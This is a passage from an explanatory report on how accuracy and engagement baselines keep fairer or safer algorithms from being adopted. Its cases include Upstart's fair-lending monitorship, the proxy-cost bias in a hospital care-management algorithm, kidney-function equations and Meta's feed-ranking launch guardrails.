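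But a reliable difference may still be too small to matter, which is why a non-inferiority test has a margin. In the example, the upper limit on the alternative's extra error is about 6 points, so the alternative passes with a margin of 10 points and fails with a margin of 5. The parties would still have to agree on the margin, but they could argue about defaults and profits instead of standard errors. The monitor describes some lenders that already do something similar. They tolerate a 5% drop in a common accuracy measure before they rebuild a model, and they apply the same limit to fairer alternatives.

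Upstart had commercial as well as statistical reasons for its position. In the final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the company argues that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible, because the banks and investors that fund its loans are very sensitive to accuracy. The profit estimates partly support this. Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so Model 2 would have raised its revenue at first, but its partners would have borne the expected loss and might have taken their money elsewhere.

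The monitor replied that if an alternative has to match the current model's accuracy exactly, fairer models "may rarely if ever be adopted". Developers have already tuned the current model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so almost any change made for another reason will lower the score a little. When Upstart updates its model for ordinary reasons, it generally requires a statistically significant gain, usually of at least one point. The company would adopt a fairer model that met that standard anyway, so a search for fairer models held to the same standard would add nothing.

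Upstart accepted nearly everything else. It now tests for disparities before every update, searches for alternatives when a group's ratio is below 0.90, and applies the monitor's other limits. It also developed a search technique that uses a second model to detect disparities and feed corrections back to the first. But it planned to use this technique mainly when a ratio is below 0.80, citing cost. Upstart says its approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

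The company also proposed a special lending programme that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, selected partly by where they lived. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to take part. The programme might have helped some borrowers, but the company could have left its main model unchanged.

### Model multiplicity

The monitor found several candidates after changing only the variables and the training settings. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that this should be common because many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well, which it calls "model multiplicity".

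Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in each of two groups, and 300 in each group would repay. Two models each make 100 mistakes, all of them refusals of people who would have repaid:

| | Wrongly refused, group A | Wrongly refused, group B | Approval rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20 | 80 | 56% and 44% | 0.79 |
| Second model | 50 | 50 | 50% and 50% | 1.00 |

Both models classify 90% of applicants correctly. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the fairer one and may never notice that it exists.

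Black and colleagues conclude that a company should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for equally accurate, fairer models before using a model that creates a disparity. Under the usual procedure, the rejected applicant has to produce the alternative. But the company has the data and already tries many versions of a model during development, so it can compare their disparities with little extra work. They also argue that a company can hardly call its model "necessary" if it could easily have found an equally accurate, fairer one.

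The proposal would require the company to show how it searched for fairer models, why it stopped, and how it decides whether to adopt those it finds. Larger disparities would justify more expensive searches. Employment law offers some precedent. In the early 1970s, several federal appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and federal hiring guidelines from 1978 called for employers to look for alternatives when validating a test. Since 1991, however, the employment statute has placed the burden of proving an alternative on the worker.

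Black and colleagues argue that comparing models' outcomes by race is not itself a racial preference, because the developer is choosing between general rules, neither of which uses an applicant's race. They accept that some techniques, such as training a model to equalise approval rates, may raise legal concerns.

In the Upstart case, Model 2 was "equally accurate" only in the sense that its error was within the monitor's limit, and by Upstart's test it may well have been worse. Black and colleagues present the case as evidence that multiplicity works in practice. They define two models as equivalent if their performance differs by less than a threshold, ε (epsilon), so the claim that fairer and equally accurate models nearly always exist depends on how large ε is. The monitor said in its final report that some loss of measured accuracy was common in its experience.

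### What a search can and cannot establish

A fairer model can look good on existing records and fail on new applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly those past borrowers who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity on the new ones, but it is useless for choosing among new applicants. Given enough flexibility in designing a rule, someone challenging a lender can nearly always beat the current model on data both sides have already seen.

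Developers normally avoid this by testing on records they have set aside. In a lawsuit, there may be no unused records left, because both sides have had access to all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to do as well in future, and to be more suspicious of a complicated model than a simple one. This requires judgement, so courts cannot decide on a single accuracy score alone.

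A lender may choose arbitrarily between two models that look identical in development. If the rejected model later turns out to be fairer, it would be harsh to blame the lender for its original choice, but now that the lender knows, it has good reason to switch. A court may need one standard for deciding whether the lender did wrong and another for deciding what it should do next.

Laufer and colleagues also work out when accuracy and equal approval rates must conflict. They score a model by the share of creditworthy applicants it approves, minus λ (lambda) times the share of uncreditworthy applicants it approves, where λ reflects how costly bad loans are. A rule with equal approval rates and at least the same score exists only if the current model's score is no higher than:

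U* = 1 − min(n₁ ÷ n₊, λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of each group that are creditworthy, with group 1 having the higher share. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 80% and 60% would repay, and λ is 1. Then:

U* = 1 − (1,000 ÷ 1,400) × 0.20 ≈ 0.86

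A model that approves 85% of creditworthy applicants and 20% of the others scores 0.65, far below this limit, so the lender can't argue that the disparity is mathematically unavoidable. But the proof that a fairer rule exists assumes full knowledge of who would repay. The lender may not be able to find that rule from the information on a loan application.

Finding the least discriminatory model can also take an impractical amount of computation. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. They also prove that a lender with full information can efficiently get very close to the best answer. The difficulty could therefore justify not looking for the best possible model, but it wouldn't justify refusing to search for a less discriminatory one.

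The researchers tried a simple search on a standard income dataset. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of the data and chose the version with the smallest disparity on a separate set of records. On a third set, not used in the choice, the disparity was smaller on average than before and the model performed just as well. But as the number of versions grew, the researchers became less likely to have picked the fairest one, because some versions look fair by luck. A regulator should therefore expect a search like this to find a better model, but not to prove that nothing better exists.

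Outsiders have a harder task because, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out, straightforward searches require access to the trained model or much of its training data. A newer statistical test, in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), puts the burden of proof on the challenger, as does the improvability test described earlier.

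People also disagree about what "less discriminatory" should mean. *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) notes that the traditional analysis considers only whether approval rates are equal. A model could approve two groups at equal rates and still be much worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in one of them. The monitor tried to guard against this with its limit on accuracy for each group, but did not get as far as checking Model 2 against it.

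### Classic FICO

A set of credit scores called Classic FICO was the mortgage market's baseline for about two decades. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy many American home loans, required lenders to use it. These scores do not count on-time rent or utility payments, which disadvantages people who have paid rent reliably but borrowed little.

In 2018 Congress told the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to create a process for approving other credit scores. Under the agency's 2019 rule, a new score had to pass tests of accuracy, reliability and integrity. The two companies then had to assess how it would work in their own systems and compare its fair-lending effects with those of the score in use.

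In October 2022 the FHFA approved two credit scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, and described both as more accurate than Classic FICO. Both can count rent, utility and phone payments that appear in credit files. The agency planned to require both scores with every loan, but lenders, investors and insurers had built their prices and software around the old score, and the change was slow. In July 2025 the FHFA announced that lenders could choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO.

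Here the alternatives had met the standard Upstart wanted, since the regulator had found them more accurate. They were approved, but the old score stayed in use. The delay was partly justified because a mistake in pricing mortgages could affect the whole market, but it harmed people whom Classic FICO underrated.

### The law in December 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all kinds of credit, and the CFPB applies it through Regulation B, which formerly recognised disparate impact. The official commentary said a practice could be illegal if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. The monitor based much of its case for Model 2 on that phrase.

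The CFPB has removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. When it proposed the change in November 2025, it argued that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in employment and housing cases. The proposal followed Executive Order 14281, which argues that disparate impact liability pushes businesses to consider race to avoid lawsuits.

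The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups are challenging the rule in court. Congress has not changed the Act, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact, so a borrower could still argue that it does. For now, though, a lender with a model like Upstart's has much less reason to fear federal action if it rejects a fairer alternative. If the challengers win, the old wording could return, along with the unanswered question of how much accuracy a lender must give up.

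The Fair Housing Act separately covers mortgages. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the act allows disparate impact claims, and the CFPB cannot change that by amending Regulation B. In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development declined to require that a fairer alternative be "equally effective", requiring only that it serve the lender's interests.

The Justice Department has taken the stricter view in employment law. Its Office of Legal Counsel (June 2026) wrote that workers must prove, with specific evidence, that an available alternative would be "equally effective". The opinion does not govern lending, but a court that applied the same standard to credit would come close to Upstart's position. But Black and colleagues argue that Congress rejected the "equally effective" wording in 1991, two years after the Supreme Court adopted it.

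States can also act. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over claims that it had failed to test its AI models for disparate impact. According to the attorney general, one model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The complaint resembles the one that led to the Upstart monitorship, but this time a public official could demand changes. Earnest agreed to test its models and set up formal oversight of them. Because the case settled, no court decided how accurate a fairer model would have to be.

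## Clinical decision support: judging new tools by the old tool's target

Upstart and its monitor disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model, but both measured accuracy with Upstart's own Error Metric. Hospitals have a more basic decision to make about what a tool should predict. Many use software that predicts a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as the future cost of a patient's care in place of how ill the patient is. If the proxy understates one group's needs, the software will too. A new tool that corrects the error will look less accurate when the hospital tests it against the same proxy.

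### The care-management algorithm

The best-known example is an algorithm that hospitals use to choose patients for an intensive care-management programme. These programmes have limited places and give people with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used.

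The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the year ahead. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending automatically qualified for the programme. Doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but in this case they had its inputs, target and scores, along with patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same score.

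Yet the software predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that looked for bias by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found almost none.

The bias arose because Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other possible reasons for the gap, such as trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. The software correctly predicted that less would be spent on Black patients' care, and the hospital treated this as a sign that they needed less help.

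### What changes when the target changes

The study gives two estimates of how a better target would change enrolment. The larger comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real tool could not fully match this result, because the simulation used patients' race and the illnesses they turned out to have.

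The smaller estimate is more realistic. The researchers trained three new models in the same way but with different targets, using two-thirds of the data, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
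| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from cost to illness nearly doubles the Black share, although none of the models uses race.

Suppose the hospital already uses the cost model and will replace it only with one that does no worse at finding expensive patients. The illness model fails this test because the patients it selects account for 12.1% of costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. If the hospital had started with the illness model and required any replacement to find as much illness, the cost model would have failed, because the patients it selects account for 10.5% of illness, compared with 14.8% for the illness model. Each model is better at predicting its own target, so the rule keeps whichever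 one the hospital installed first. Requiring a new model to do no worse on both measures would not help, because each model does worse than the other on one of them.

The industry judged these tools in much the same way. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A vendor that switched to predicting illness would probably have ranked lower.

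Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses in each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors' review was a weak safeguard, though they may not be wholly to blame, because enrolment also depended on practical matters that aren't in the data.

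The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost target with an index combining health and cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

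### Testing whether the algorithm can be improved

Auerbach and colleagues used this hospital's data to try out their test of whether a better algorithm is available. They had records for 48,784 patients, of whom 5,582 were Black. They measured accuracy separately for Black and white patients, as the average number of chronic illnesses the selected patients had in the following year, so a higher number means the algorithm found sicker people. They measured unfairness as the difference between the two averages, because if the selected Black patients are sicker than the selected white patients, Black patients probably had to be sicker to be selected.

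Write A for a group's accuracy and G for the gap between groups, with "old" for the hospital's algorithm and "new" for a candidate. The candidate counts as an improvement only if all three of these hold:

- A(new, Black) > (1 + a) × A(old, Black)
- A(new, white) > (1 + a) × A(old, white)
- G(new) < (1 − f) × G(old)

The analyst sets a and f, the sizes of the improvements required in accuracy and fairness. If both are zero, any improvement is enough. A negative value of a allows some loss of accuracy, as the margin does in a non-inferiority test.

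For each of seven random splits of the records, Auerbach and colleagues trained a candidate algorithm to predict illness and selected the 3% of patients with the highest scores, as the hospital's algorithm did. They tested the three conditions separately and kept the highest of the three p-values, so strong evidence for white patients could not make up for weak evidence for Black patients. They counted the improvement as proved if the median of the seven resulting p-values was below 0.025.

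When there is no improvement, a single test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. An analyst who ran ten independent tests and reported only the most favorable would have a 40% chance of a false alarm. The median p-value across seven splits falls below the threshold only if at least four of the seven p-values do. The threshold is 0.025 instead of 0.05 because the median is guaranteed only to give false alarms at most twice as often as a single test.

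In the first split, the Black patients selected by the hospital's algorithm averaged 6.33 illnesses, and those selected by the candidate averaged 7.44. For white patients, the average rose from 5.14 to 7.35, so the gap between the groups fell from 1.19 to 0.09. The median p-value over all seven splits was 0.0001. Simpler candidates, including an ordinary linear regression, did almost as well.

Auerbach and colleagues then raised f to see how large an improvement they could prove. The data supported a reduction in the gap of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. The measured reduction was more than 70% in every split, but some of that could have been due to chance.

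They also ran the test with a different measure of accuracy, the average cost of the patients selected, while still measuring unfairness by illness. This time the test could not establish any improvement. The patients were the same and the candidates still predicted illness, but the new accuracy measure matched the task the manufacturer had designed the hospital's algorithm to do.

A candidate trained to predict cost might have passed, as Auerbach and colleagues acknowledge, so this failure does not prove that a new tool cannot predict cost better than the old one. But the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained selected few Black patients.

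The choice of measure could therefore decide a legal dispute. If the hospital says it wants to find the sickest patients, a challenger can prove that a fairer algorithm would do this better, but the challenger has no such proof if the hospital says it wants to find the most expensive patients. Both sides could use honest statistics and still reach opposite conclusions, so they need to argue first about what the programme is for.

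Even a hospital that mainly wants to save money has reason to doubt total cost as a target. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mostly by preventing crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, while it increases spending on primary care. Avoidable cost fits that purpose better than total cost, and the model that predicted avoidable cost selected about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model did.

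### The fairness-accuracy frontier

*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) estimates the full set of best possible trade-offs, known as the frontier. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm has errors at least as low for each group and a gap between the groups' errors at least as small, while doing strictly better on at least one of these three measures.

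Suppose an algorithm makes errors for 10% of one group and 20% of the other. An alternative with error rates of 10% and 15% beats it, but one with rates of 12% and 13% does not, because the first group does worse, even though the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1. Some algorithms on the frontier may have higher errors for both groups than others on it, if their gap is smaller, so being on the frontier does not make an algorithm the best choice.

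Liu and Molinari provide a way to test whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier and to estimate how far it is from the fairest point. The improvability test's main weakness is that it depends on the analyst finding a good candidate, and their method avoids this. But Auerbach and colleagues point out that the method uses one measure for both accuracy and fairness, and that it can't account for limits such as having places for only 3% of patients. It also doesn't solve the target problem, because an algorithm can be on the frontier for predicting cost but far from the frontier for predicting illness.

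### Knee pain and X-ray grades

For the knee X-ray software described earlier, the questionable target is a radiologist's grade. In a 2021 study of about 4,200 people, Pierson and colleagues trained the neural network on patients' pain reports. Its predictions explained far more of the racial gap in pain than the grades did, and they explained 16% of the variation in pain across all patients, compared with 10% for the grades. A perfect copy of the grades could explain no more than the grades do, so the network's predictions had to differ from them for many knees. A test of agreement with radiologists counts each difference as a mistake, so device clearance based on such a test would favour software that misses the same things as the radiologists.

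Pierson and colleagues estimated that using the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. But the study did not follow patients who had surgery because of the new score, so it cannot show that they would benefit. More than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained. The causes might lie outside the knee or in details that an X-ray does not capture.

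### Kidney function and the transplant list

Doctors usually use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Measuring filtration directly takes hours and requires an injected tracer, so few patients have it done. An equation introduced in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured level of filtration.

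In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their filtration rate falls to 20 or below. Take two patients of the same age and sex with identical blood tests. If the equation puts the white patient at 18, it puts the Black patient at:

18 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9

The white patient can start building up waiting time, but the Black patient has to wait until their kidneys get worse.

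In 2021 a national task force recommended a new equation that does not use race. Its developers had tested both equations on about 4,000 people whose filtration they could compare with direct measurements. The median errors, in the same units as the threshold of 20, were:

| | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 3.7 too high | 3.6 too low |
| Other patients | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |

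A rule that no group's estimates may become less accurate would have blocked this change, because the error for other patients grew from 0.5 to 3.9. For Black patients, the size of the error hardly changed but its direction reversed. An estimate that is too high can delay specialist care and a place on the transplant list, while one that is too low can lead doctors to withhold a useful medicine or prescribe too small a dose. Deciding which of these errors is worse, or whether race belongs in the equation, takes more than accuracy figures.

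A better measurement can reduce the conflict. Equations that combine creatinine with a second blood marker, cystatin C, are more accurate and have smaller differences between the groups, even when they leave out race. But the extra test costs more, and not every laboratory offers it.

The American transplant network banned race-adjusted estimates in 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to find Black patients on the list whose waiting time would have started earlier without the adjustment, and to credit them with the lost time. By March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had received credit, averaging two years each. Comparing the accuracy of the two equations would not have led to this step, because that comparison concerns only future estimates. Kidneys are scarce, so moving these patients up the list meant that some others would wait longer. A harm cap that allowed nobody's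 position to worsen would have left the lost time uncorrected.

### The case for the established measure

Familiar measures have advantages. Insurers record costs for all their patients in much the same way, so hospitals can compare tools with each other and over time. Doctors have decades of research that uses the standard X-ray grades. If every vendor could choose its own target, each would be tempted to pick the one that made its product look best, and hospitals would struggle to compare the products.

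New targets also have errors. A count of chronic illnesses includes only diagnosed ones, so it can miss serious illnesses in someone who rarely sees a doctor. If Black patients have less access to care, the count probably understates their needs too, and a model trained on it could repeat some of the old bias. Obermeyer and colleagues partly dealt with this by checking blood pressure and laboratory results, though these also exist only for people who get tested. A simple count also gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. Pain reports vary with mood and sleep, and patients who want surgery have a reason to exaggerate.

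Neither cost nor illness measures how much a care-management programme would help a particular patient. Hospitals assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, but some may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference. Finding out who benefits most would require a trial that gave places to some patients at random.

These are good reasons to test a new target carefully, but they apply to the old one as well. Cost's long record as a measure of spending does not make it a good measure of need. A hospital can keep the old measure for comparison without relying on it alone to choose a model. In the table of three models, a margin of 5 points on costs would allow the illness model, whose patients account for 4.4 points less of all costs and 4.3 points more of all chronic illnesses. A margin of 3 points would allow only the avoidable-cost model. Comparing the models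 on both measures would show the hospital this trade-off, but it would still have to decide how much finding the extra illness is worth.

### Do hospitals look for these errors?

Hospitals buy many of their predictive tools, often from the company that supplies their electronic health records. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports from a national survey that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their records system in 2024, and that 80% of those hospitals used models from the company that supplied the system.

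The share of these hospitals that had checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. Another 17% had checked some or a few. In 21% of hospitals, the respondent did not know, even though the survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's technology. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analyses the same survey for a slightly larger group of hospitals and finds that 53% had used their own patients' data to check most or all models for bias. About a third did not routinely test for accuracy or bias, or monitor models after installation.

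These figures may be too favourable, because hospitals reported on themselves and only about half of those surveyed replied. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models.

The surveys also don't show what hospitals compared the predictions with. A hospital that checked the care-management algorithm against its cost records would have answered "yes" to the surveys' question about bias and missed the problem. A federal nondiscrimination rule covers patient care tools, but a hospital that tests a tool only against the tool's own target can overlook the kind of disparity the rule is meant to address.

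The use that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is still common. In a 2025 survey, 59% of hospitals said they used AI to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Their tools do not necessarily predict cost, but hospitals that have not asked the vendor may not know whether they do.

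A hospital can look for this kind of error without access to the model's inner workings. It can take patients with similar scores and compare demographic groups on something the tool does not predict. If the tool predicts cost, the hospital could compare blood pressure, kidney function or the number of chronic illnesses. Small hospitals will have trouble doing this alone. In a hospital with 5,000 patients, 150 would have scores above the 97th percentile, and if 12% of them were Black, the comparison would include only 18 Black patients. The vendor could pool records from many hospitals, as the manufacturer of the care-management algorithm did after the researchers showed it what to look for.

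## Recommender systems: launch tests that protect engagement

Social media companies also rely on a proxy target, mostly engagement (clicks, comments, shares and time spent), for their recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. Facebook's feed once showed friends' posts with the newest first. Today the software predicts how a user will respond to each post, for example how likely they are to share it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the post with the highest total. The switch to ranking led Facebook's users to spend 40% more time in the app each day, according to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that American school districts filed in a case against Meta and other companies.

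### How a platform tests a change

Before launching a new version of the ranking, engineers usually run a randomised comparison, or A/B test, in which some users get the new ranking and the others keep the current one. The engineers choose a target measure that the change is supposed to improve, and several guardrail metrics that it must not lower beyond a set limit. A guardrail on time spent or revenue is a performance floor. A platform can also set a harm cap, for example on the number of people who see violent posts.

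Suppose a platform tests a ranking that shows fewer threatening posts, with 8 million users in each group for two weeks. The figures are invented:

| | Current ranking | New ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who see a threat in a given week | 8.0% | 7.0% | −1 point |
| Time spent per user per day | 40.00 minutes | 39.88 minutes | −0.30% |

The platform allows time spent to fall by at most 0.2%. If the standard deviation of time spent is 45 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.41% to −0.19%. The new ranking fails because the data do not rule out a loss of more than 0.2%. On a platform with 100 million users, keeping the current ranking instead of the new one means that a million more people will see a threat each week and the average user will spend seven more seconds a day in the app.

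Users may have spent some of those seven seconds reading the threats. If they spent six seconds on threats, time spent on everything else fell by only about 0.05%, and the change would have passed a guardrail that excluded time spent on threats. An ordinary time-spent guardrail includes time spent on harmful posts in the performance it protects.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) favours two tests for each guardrail: a non-inferiority test and a test for any reliable decline. The second is partly a safeguard against margins that are wider than necessary. With a margin of 0.5%, the new ranking would pass the first test but fail the second, because the whole interval is below zero. A very large platform can detect tiny losses, so the second test leaves it with almost no margin, much like the comparison Upstart preferred. On a small platform with 500,000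 users in each group, even a change with no effect on time spent would usually fail the non-inferiority test at a 0.2% margin.

### What a two-week test misses

Some harms take longer than two weeks to appear. If a platform sends more notifications, people may open the app more often at first but delete it months later because they feel they have lost control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation that gives some evidence for this. In a survey, 56% of teenage users said they had difficulty managing their time on social media, and those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. They may have had other reasons, so the survey doesn't prove that heavy use led them to delete it. But it suggests that a short test can count extra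 use as a success even when some of that use later leads people to delete the app.

The benefits of a less compulsive app can also be slow to appear. Time spent on the app falls at once, but any gain in users' sleep or loyalty may come after the test has ended.

A longer test would still miss how publishers respond. Publishers write for the whole platform, so they have little reason to change their posts while only 1% of users see a new ranking. Once a ranking that rewards anger reaches everyone, they have a reason to write angrier posts. A test that shows both groups the same posts cannot detect this change. It also underestimates the benefit of a ranking that stops rewarding anger, because publishers would write less angry posts only after the launch.

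Many outcomes never enter the test. An app records clicks automatically, but a company has to ask people about depression or poor sleep, and not everyone will answer. The company can keep a small group on the old ranking for a year to look for slow effects, although this does not solve the problem with publishers.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-known launch decisions became public in 2021 through leaked internal Facebook documents. Many concern "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a measure that Facebook made central to its ranking in January 2018. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes how it was scored. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with adjustments for how the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a post with 50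 angry comments outscored a post with 1,000 likes, by 1,500 points to 1,000.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would improve people's well-being and that time spent on Facebook would probably fall, as it did. Internal documents show that the company also had a commercial motive. Comments and other interactions had been declining, and it feared people would eventually leave. Tests in August 2018 found that the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Facebook was therefore willing to give up some time spent to protect other kinds of engagement.

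The company's researchers soon found side effects. Misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had increased the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. In a Facebook survey in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

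One proposed remedy was to stop boosting posts that the software expected people to share or comment on along a long chain of reshares. In early tests on health and civic posts, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it. That April, she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

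This is a performance floor with an undefined margin, since nobody outside the company knows what counted as "material". Hagey and Horwitz do not report how much the wider change would have lowered MSI, so it is also hard to compare the benefit Facebook gave up with the engagement it kept. But any loss would have included comments on the false and divisive posts that the change was meant to reduce. Facebook had adopted MSI two years earlier to improve the feed, but protecting MSI now meant preserving the feed's faults.

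Facebook disputed the wider accusation. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Fortune (2021) reported that Monika Bickert, the head of global policy management, denied that the company had put engagement ahead of safety. Facebook also moved some way towards the rejected proposal, saying in August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

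### Project Daisy and the court cases

The school districts' November 2025 brief quotes many more internal documents. The districts selected them to win a lawsuit, but some contain launch-test figures that Meta had never published.

Project Daisy was a plan to hide the number of likes on Instagram posts. Meta's researchers found that it made teenagers and adults compare their likes with other people's less often. In tests in early 2020, it also lowered advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%, about the same loss of time as in the example above. Meta shelved the plan, then offered it as an optional setting in 2021. Only 0.72% of users switched it on after the launch, and 3.48% of young Instagram users did so between January 2023 and March 2025.

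The districts blame the loss of engagement and revenue. The documents they quote also show some doubt about the benefit. Zuckerberg was not convinced that hiding likes for everyone would be positive, and the sender of another message asked for stronger evidence that the feature mattered. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) cites several studies that found little evidence of a link between social media use and mental health. Still, members of Meta's safety teams complained that the company had set an impossibly high bar for improvements in well-being.

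Optional settings can satisfy a guardrail because hardly anyone uses them. In 2021 Meta considered a reminder called "Take a Break", which would prompt people to stop after 20 minutes. According to the school districts' brief, the team wanted to test it as a default for new teenage users but could not, because leaders thought that withdrawing it later would look bad. Meta launched an optional version instead, having calculated that this would not affect time spent or revenue. It expected fewer than 1% of teenagers to use the reminder, and 0.45% of users adopted it. The decision also meant that nobody collected the data that could have shown whether the default worked, just as an employer that never hires certain applicants collects no data on how they would perform.

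Meta also limited how much a ranking change could worsen safety. According to the brief, the limit was 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. Meta's expert witness accepted that this could plausibly be read as too little protection for teenagers. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since there are fewer teenagers and measurements of smaller groups are noisier. But the higher limit still permits more harm to teenagers, and Meta could have run larger or longer tests on them instead.

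Growth estimates could count against a safety feature before any test. *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), the campaign group Tech Oversight Project's summary of the court filings, reports that by 2020 Meta's growth team expected Instagram to lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if accounts were private by default. The group says Meta began making accounts private by default only in 2024.

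Meta has also used the word "guardrail" for a limit on lost revenue. In articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025 the staff who vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Lost revenue counted towards the limit whether it came from scam advertisements or from honest ones blocked by mistake. Meta had estimated that scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, a share 67 times the limit. A spokesman said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit and that the 10.1% was a rough estimate that included many legitimate advertisements.

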